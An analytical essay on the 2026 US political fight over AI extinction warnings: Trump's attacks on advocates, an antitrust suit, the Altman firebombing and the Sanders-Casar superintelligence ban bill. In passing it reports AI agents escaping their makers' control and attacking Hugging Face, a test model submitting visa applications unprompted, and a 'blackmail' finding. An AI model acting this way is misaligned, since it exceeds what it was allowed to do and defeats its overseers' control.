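Senator Ted Cruz responded to Coxon's post with "scary as hell", which surprised people because he had led the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He appears to have made the remark before Trump's posts of 14 September, so it is weaker evidence of a revolt than it looks. It shows how a Republican friendly to the industry reacted when his party had no agreed position.

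Better evidence suggests that the cue did not settle the matter. In early October, three weeks into the campaign, Business Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Jay Clayton as AI czar* still described lawmakers of both parties as alarmed and calling for more action. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, already had a bill on advanced AI before the House. He had introduced an amended version on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape.

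Outside Congress, conservative activists used the same populist language as Trump, but they saw the AI industry as the arrogant elite, and his attack on the advocates did not change their view. Humans First, whose planned protests against data centres had drawn Andreessen's attention in July, complained that the "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now wanted unlimited freedom to build dangerous AI.

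The group's history also shows how hard it is to keep such an alliance together. The group grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up and got its early money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. One of its conservatives told the Examiner that the cooperation had been a great idea in theory, but the left and the right worked in completely different ways. Republicans who distrust AI companies can therefore work either with advocates whose funders their party's leaders denounce or with a president who wants the companies to build faster.

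### The antitrust lawsuit

On Friday 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the competing companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' letter of July and mostly took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded to Amodei's essay within hours.

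The plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs accept much of the advocates' warning but oppose the remedy that the laboratory heads proposed, so the case fits oddly with the administration's campaign. Private citizens brought the case, and no government agency is a plaintiff.

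Lawyers disagree about the antitrust argument. The Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, forbids rivals to agree on reducing what they jointly produce. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that the laboratories had weakened their legal position by how they described their plans, because antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement cuts output and only then what it was for. He thought the companies should have announced joint work on safety procedures, with delayed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagreed, arguing that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output and that the law protects restraints that serve a legitimate joint project.

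The plaintiffs must also show that an agreement existed. Musk's first reply to Amodei was three words long, and publicly endorsing a rival's essay falls short of agreeing on release dates. But Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories or "at least enable" them, which suggests he thought such talks carried a legal risk.

Sacks used that request against him, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and calling the proposed antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. WKNO nevertheless counts Sacks among those who backed the warnings, because of a post telling the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Next to his other statements, the post reads more like a dare than an endorsement, inviting each company to slow down alone and accept the consequences, which the July letter said none of them could risk. In *AI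 & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded also opposed a formal exemption, although they welcomed guidance from regulators.

### What the government did

Although Trump talked of traitors, no federal investigation of AI risk advocates or rule against them was publicly known by early December 2026. Press accounts of the campaign do not report a funding cut either, and the advocates' organisations rely largely on private donations, so the government has little funding to withdraw. Three official actions came close to such measures and need to be distinguished from the rhetoric.

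The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is the most serious of these actions, and it predates the September campaign. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) traces it to the company's demand for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That speech concerned the military's use of AI, not extinction.

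In a second action, two Republican committee chairmen in Congress, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, sent a letter on 22 September asking the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine tax-exempt groups that the chairmen linked to China and accused of funding opposition to data centres. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), from the partisan site RedState, names the main targets as the Party for Socialism and Liberation and a network around Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai. There is some evidence of Chinese interference. OpenAI had banned accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity prices, but it did not describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed. The letter was part of the government's response to the backlash against the technology, and none of the groups RedState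 names campaigns about superintelligence.

The third is harder to assess. An IRS task force set up under a presidential memorandum on political violence has opened at least four criminal investigations and referred tax-exempt groups for audit, according to FIRE's *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech*. FIRE, a free-speech group, says outsiders do not yet know whom the task force is investigating. Nothing public connects it with AI groups. An organisation that had just heard the president talk of treason might still worry, and an unexplained investigation can discourage people from speaking even if they are never investigated.

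The accusations continued after the September posts. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced personal and financial ties between effective altruism and two nonprofits that had helped to organise the July letter. Such ties do not by themselves establish a conspiracy. The accusations did not obviously harm the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that it was "on an up right now", citing attendance at a conference in New York in mid-October, and that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain its ideas. He has an interest in sounding optimistic, and conference attendance is weak evidence of how the wider public regards the movement.

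Meanwhile, policy moved some way towards the people Trump was attacking. On 19 September he promised an "AI Force" and a new AI czar. He wrote that the government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry but would be "looking for BAD", using existing criminal and civil law, as quoted in The News International's *Trump’s ‘AI force’ and ‘AI Czar’ roles explained* (2026). Ten days later the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the AI Force, by then called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton opposed a pause because he expected other countries to carry on. Michael, who had called the advocates' ideas dystopian, became a vice chair.

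The task force first met on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It discussed no new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, on subjects that include "model control and accountability". Its leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting such incidents at a meeting on 12 November. Michael, who had accused advocates of scaring people, was now designing an early-warning system for AI systems that get out of their makers' control.

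By 4 December, the companies that signed the accord had committed to hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee will meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have kept their commitments, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord is not legally binding, but it adopts a weaker form of Amodei's first proposal. iDNES.cz also reported that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had discussed AI and agreed that it needed safeguards. At the end of September, Trump had said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

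## Are the charges against the advocates sound?

Most of the accusations in the September campaign predate it, and several are also made by people who want AI regulated and don't like Trump. Their usefulness to a politician doesn't make them false. Some of the charges concern the advocates' money or motives, and proving those wouldn't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. The charges about China and forecasting bear directly on whether anyone should act on the warnings.

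### A few wealthy donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, has spent years mapping the groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She has found hundreds and traces much of their money to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and Sam Bankman-Fried. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt says the four have given more than $1 billion combined and calls the result a "top down" movement. David Sacks took up her research and called the funding "propaganda money".

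Her total covers efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, including technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The two figures are compatible, but neither is the cost of a campaign aimed at the public.

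That campaign is recent and much cheaper. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects since last year and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would take more than 80 years to match the $100 million the industry put into its super PAC, Leading the Future. Other groups also pay creators, so the full sum is larger, and viewers of sponsored videos are partly hearing what a donor paid for. Sponsorship can also reach a much larger audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.8 million for a single episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored.

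The claim that donors created the public's distrust of AI is much harder to defend. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If the donors were trying to make people fear extinction, they had little success. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a similar point to Roytburg, and added that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work promotes scientific progress and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concerns about AI.

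The charge is partly right. Weiss-Blatt has good evidence that a few donors built the organisations, but Sacks's further claim that their money turned Americans against AI is unsupported.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Safety rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. It adds 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one, so the richer company might welcome it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, think licences, thresholds based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures could all disadvantage small developers and open-source projects in this way, depending on how lawmakers design the rules.

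Vice President Vance's "Trojan horse" remark was a version of this charge. Some super PACs make a narrower one, accusing advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes these super PACs as backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. Moskovitz and Tallinn, both leading donors to AI safety, were also early investors in Anthropic, so they stood to gain from the success of a company known for caution. That is a real conflict of interest, but the accusers have one too, since Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic.

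The charge that large AI companies want regulation to crush small competitors fits poorly with actual bills. California's SB 1047 put the burden on the largest developers and spared most start-ups, yet Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Critics reasonably worried that the bill might make openly released models scarcer and so hurt the small firms that build on them, but a company trying to crush small competitors would have been unlikely to choose this bill.

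The charge also groups together people who want different things. MIRI wants to ban the product that the laboratories are trying to build, which is hard to explain as an attempt to help them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Anthropic answers that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including Anthropic.

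The charge is partly right as a warning about how to write safety rules and about rules that laboratories propose for themselves, but it is unsupported as an explanation of why independent advocates warn about extinction.

### The race with China

Trump's version of this charge assumes that the danger from AI is imaginary. A better version is that the danger is real, but a slowdown that reduces it would also increase the risk of an autocratic regime gaining a decisive lead in superintelligence. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do the world grievous harm, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too", a line quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*.

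The disagreement over delaying AI depends partly on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 6% but make a decisive Chinese lead 20 percentage points more likely. The delay would then be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than a fifth as bad as losing control. Someone who expects loss of control to cause extinction will probably accept the delay, while someone who thinks engineers will handle the problem will refuse it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little who builds it first. The calculation also leaves out how carefully a Chinese laboratory would work and whether Chinese developers would slow down if they no longer had Americans to catch.

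Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of beating China involves anti-Asian racism. Racism may explain some of the popular appeal of such talk, but Altman's argument would apply to any authoritarian rival.

The charge is strongest against a slowdown by one country alone. A federal ban such as the one Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose would not stop AI development in China. The charge is much weaker against MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban, and against the signers of the July letter, who asked for ways to slow everyone down together. Those advocates still need to explain why China would agree and how countries would verify compliance. Trump and Xi's reported agreement that AI needs safeguards is encouraging but commits neither side to a limit.

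### Extinction as advertising

Trump thinks alarm about AI hurts the industry, but the researchers who study AI's present harms think the industry profits from it. Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for a wave of public outrage out of proportion to the harm that set it off, usually one in which officials and newspapers turn on a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic over AI reverses the usual pattern, because the loudest alarm comes from the people who sell the technology. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, which appeals to investors. Meanwhile, the public argues about a machine that does not exist and pays less attention to AI's effects on power grids, water and working conditions, and to its use of other people's writing and art.

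In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball says he thinks Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who create things beyond ordinary understanding, and that journalists therefore defer to anyone who builds AI. He was dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims of Coxon and Evan Hubinger came from.

Some evidence supports the charges. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Gizmodo recalls executives who all but begged Congress for regulation while trying to sell their products to the government. Luccioni and LaCroix give a stronger example, the attack on Hugging Face. They argue that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" made a company's security failure sound like a quirk of the machine, when ordinary rules on corporate responsibility and cybersecurity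 could have applied. They are right that the company should answer for the failure. But the agents also did something it had not intended, and an inquiry into OpenAI's negligence would still have to explain why.

The charge that the warnings began as a sales technique does not fit their history well. MIRI and Nick Bostrom were writing about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Coxon gave up his shares. The companies also do not now behave as if fear sells. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in April that the industry's job was to explain why AI would be "really good" for people and their families. Ball answers part of this by saying that the technologists seem to have come to believe their own myth. That may be so, but it means giving up the claim that the warnings are a sales technique, and the advocates have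 always said they were sincere.

The events of 2026 suggest that talk of extinction mostly did not hide present harms. Opposition to data centres over bills and water became a majority position in the same year that the warnings spread. Experiments on how readers divide their worry between future and present harms can test this better than a comparison of dates. Lawmakers' attention may be scarcer than the public's. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to the rival camps had polarised policymakers over AI safety when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

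The charge is partly right about how some executives have used the warnings. The claim that the industry invented the warnings is unsupported, and there is little sign so far that they have distracted the public from other concerns.

### Poorly grounded forecasts

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, attacks the advocates' forecasts. His main example is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that one of the scenario's writers, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

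A detailed story is a poor basis for estimating the chance of disaster, because every step has to come true. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 33%. At 60% a step, the chance falls to 8%. Small changes in guesses that nobody can check therefore produce very different forecasts, which may be one reason the advocates' estimates range from about 10% to over 90%. The advocates can correctly answer that a scenario is one example among many, and that some disaster is more likely than any particular one, but they would still need a way to estimate the combined chance of the other scenarios.

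Experience will not settle the matter soon either. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2036 at 25% and another puts it at 1%. The first gives survival a 75% chance and the second 99%, so ten years of survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, favouring it by a ratio of 1.32 to 1. If humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

Pinker is less fair about dates. He remarks that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away when he wrote. But in their scenario, the killing happens in mid-2030, so 2027 cannot be its date for the end of the world. A forecaster's most likely year can also come well before the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Pinker does mention that their medians were somewhat later.

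Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check, and events of the past year have weakened the sceptics' case. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species and thought doomsday forecasts overestimated existing technology. The summer's attack on Hugging Face and AI's solution of a long-standing mathematical problem make it more believable that powerful AI will arrive soon. They provide much less evidence about whether it would kill everyone, and there is no past record for judging that part of the forecast.

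Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate with money at stake, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. The charge against exact probabilities and dates is established, but it does not show that the risk is small, because without a reliable way to estimate the risk, a figure of 1% is no better supported than 25%.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The charge that warnings incite violence rests mainly on one case. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement to a federal court, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco houses belonging to Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m., according to the complaint, he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security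 staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt in either place.

Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document in three parts. In the first, headed "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing, and listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter urging Altman to redeem himself if he survived. Moreno-Gama had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

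Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs in federal law. Craig Missakian, the U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of California, promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to his office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). California charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life.

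He pleaded not guilty in the state court on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). She had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward was not seeking it for the time being. She said he had been in acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. By late October he had also pleaded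 not guilty to the federal charges, and no verdict in either case was publicly known by early December.

Moreno-Gama had some contact with AI risk advocacy. PauseAI, a campaign group, said he had no role in it but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group flagged one as "ambiguous". Posts on a Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He had also reportedly written about "Luigi'ing" technology executives. The term refers to the man charged with murdering the head of an insurance company in 2024, and the idea did not come from any argument about superintelligence.

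OpenAI's public response put some of the blame on critics. Lehane said that part of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Gizmodo replied that Altman himself had described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". Altman was milder than Lehane. He published a photograph of his husband and child in the hope of deterring another attacker, and suggested that a critical profile in the *New Yorker* might have played a part, but he also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said the same day that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

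### Do the warnings incite violence?

The best argument for toning down the warnings comes from Abrams (2026), a researcher on extremism with no product to defend. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and feel released from ordinary moral rules. Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality, and some white supremacists attack infrastructure to hasten society's collapse. Abrams also points to the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. She directs much of her criticism at executives, including Altman, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. She wants AI leaders to discuss the risks openly in sober, factual language.

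Lehane's remark nearly equates having consequences with being to blame for them. Speech is one cause of an attack if the attack would not have happened without it. The warnings may well have been a cause in this sense, since the document found on Moreno-Gama is largely about extinction. His illness may also have been one, as may the *New Yorker* profile if Altman is right. But a magazine that prints an accurate profile is not to blame for arson. Responsibility depends on what speakers urged people to do, whether they had good reason to believe what they said, and whether they could have lowered a foreseeable danger without weakening the message. American law defines incitement more narrowly still, as speech that is intended and likely to bring about imminent lawless action.

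The campaign groups have a fairly good defense against these charges. They ask for laws and treaties, and they condemned the attack at once. Violence also makes little sense by their own analysis, because if the danger comes from a race between many companies and countries, hurting one executive will not stop it. Advocates are easier to criticize when they make a message more dramatic to attract an audience. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told creators in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail deep in an Anthropic paper. It then got 10 million views. The worst example from that spring is still the assault-rifle post by "Jonathan Doomer", an account apparently linked to the industry's side.

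Research on extremism supports only part of Abrams's argument. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), she cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. An association does not show which came first, or whether something else, such as distrust of all institutions, caused both. Fear of technology also includes fear of unemployment and surveillance, and very few people who tell pollsters they support violence ever commit it. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that there is little research on anti-technology attackers.

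Most known threats have nothing to do with extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Police have made no arrests. A CNN investigation, summarised in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, found that police in dozens of towns had received more than 100 calls about data-centre threats in a year, though hardly any led to violence. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that callers told officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, that someone should gut them like pigs, although the township had a moratorium in force and no data centre in development. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, likewise traces violent opposition to AI to economic, environmental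 and quality-of-life concerns.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that both April attacks met its definition of terrorism but that nothing connected the attackers or pointed to a wider campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). CSIS worried less about how many people fear AI than about whether some of them decide that peaceful politics cannot stop it. Its example is the African National Congress, which took up sabotage in 1961 after the South African government banned it and police crushed a peaceful protest. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a related worry that the industry's own optimists can leave people desperate by talking about AI as inevitable.

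If CSIS is right, the dangerous message is that catastrophe is coming and nothing lawful can prevent it. Advocates who think the odds are terrible can reduce that danger by suggesting specific lawful actions, such as supporting a bill or joining a protest. Officials can increase it by treating peaceful critics as suspects. Lubrano (2026) warns in *A Silent Escalation* against turning legitimate concerns about technology into a security matter, and CSIS also wants authorities to keep political channels open while protecting likely targets.

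The charge of incitement is unsupported. The weaker claim, that warnings of extinction helped one man choose his target, is plausible. The criminal cases may produce better evidence about how much those warnings mattered compared with his illness.

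## What have lawmakers proposed, and is it what advocates asked for?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published hours before Coxon's first post, described bills in Washington and London. By then, campaigners had been asking for a ban for almost a year. The Sanders-Casar bill is stricter than their request in some ways, and most of the other proposals are much milder.

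### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only with both "strong public buy-in" and agreement among most scientists that developers could build it safely and keep it under control.

These conditions are hard to apply because the sentence does not specify whose consensus counts, how large a majority it requires, or how to measure buy-in. Even the advocates disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so a consensus could take decades.

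The vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. The Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the singers Kate Bush and Grimes, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan got much of the press attention, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The list is good evidence that people of very different politics dislike the idea of superintelligence, but poor evidence that they would support the same law.

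### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar wrote a bill that defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors tightened the first definition during September. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, included any system that matched people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed people across most domains, according to a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The revised definition is still much broader than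 the usual definition of superintelligence. Read literally, it would include a system slightly better than people at 51 tasks out of 100.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two are the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

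A separate pause would apply to advanced AI, which the sponsors define by a training threshold of 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments. That makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model more than two years old is already at almost four times the threshold.

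The pause would start immediately and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

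The end of the pause therefore depends on politics as much as on safety. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, while a president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who would write lax rules.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty" and lose their intellectual property.

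### Would the bill criminalise today's models?

The libertarian magazine Reason made the most specific objection. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the ban would stop anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor trait, and that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models have at least two. Applying the definitions to Claude, Anthropic's model, is a fair way to test the objection.

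Claude probably does not count as superintelligence, though that depends on which humans it is compared with. It might already qualify against an average adult on written tasks, but this is less clear against specialists, since people still lead most of Anthropic's research. Nothing suggests that Claude could overthrow a government or disempower humanity.

There is a stronger case that Claude has one of the bill's precursor traits, the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. A defence lawyer could argue that supervised work on a quarter of the tasks does not "automate" research, but the evidence on acceleration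 is worse for Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the estimate, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross the threshold imminently, but a prosecutor would need little beyond the company's own documents.

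If courts read the deception trait literally, it would cover far more than Claude, because a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human. The word "capacity" broadens it further, since a model could break the law without ever having deceived anyone.

Reason is right, then, about the most capable models now in use. Its objection is weaker against the bill's purpose. Casar said in the press release that he wanted to stop AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". He also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and a program that reads X-rays or filters spam has none of the banned traits. The sponsors seem to expect companies to alter some models rather than destroy them, since the release refers to supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. But "greatly accelerate" is much broader than "instead of humans", and the penalties apply even to people who are merely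 reckless. Because the sponsors announced in a press release that current models have the banned traits, an executive who kept one running could not easily plead ignorance.

### Who supports the bill?

Some employees of AI companies have warned about the risks of AI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the results of building superintelligence might be wonderful or terrible, and that nobody should take such a gamble. An engineer at Google DeepMind, Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

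Other people who worry about AI would not go so far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has testified to the Senate about the technology's risks, thought parts of the bill defensible but objected to a ban that was both permanent and unilateral, according to RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expected China to carry on despite an American ban. Sanders and Casar partly anticipated this. Their bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls, but the American ban would not depend on other countries agreeing.

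MIRI wants a worldwide ban instead, but its president, Nate Soares, has also helped with a much smaller bill on research and threat assessment. Representative Brad Sherman of California consulted him on it, according to *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office. Wanting a ban is compatible with supporting more research into why one might be needed. Sherman himself thinks a pause is unlikely and complains that almost nobody is working on the truly catastrophic risks.

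President Trump firmly opposes a ban on superintelligence. The day before the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. A ban would now need unusually careful wording to avoid confusion with the government's name for all AI.

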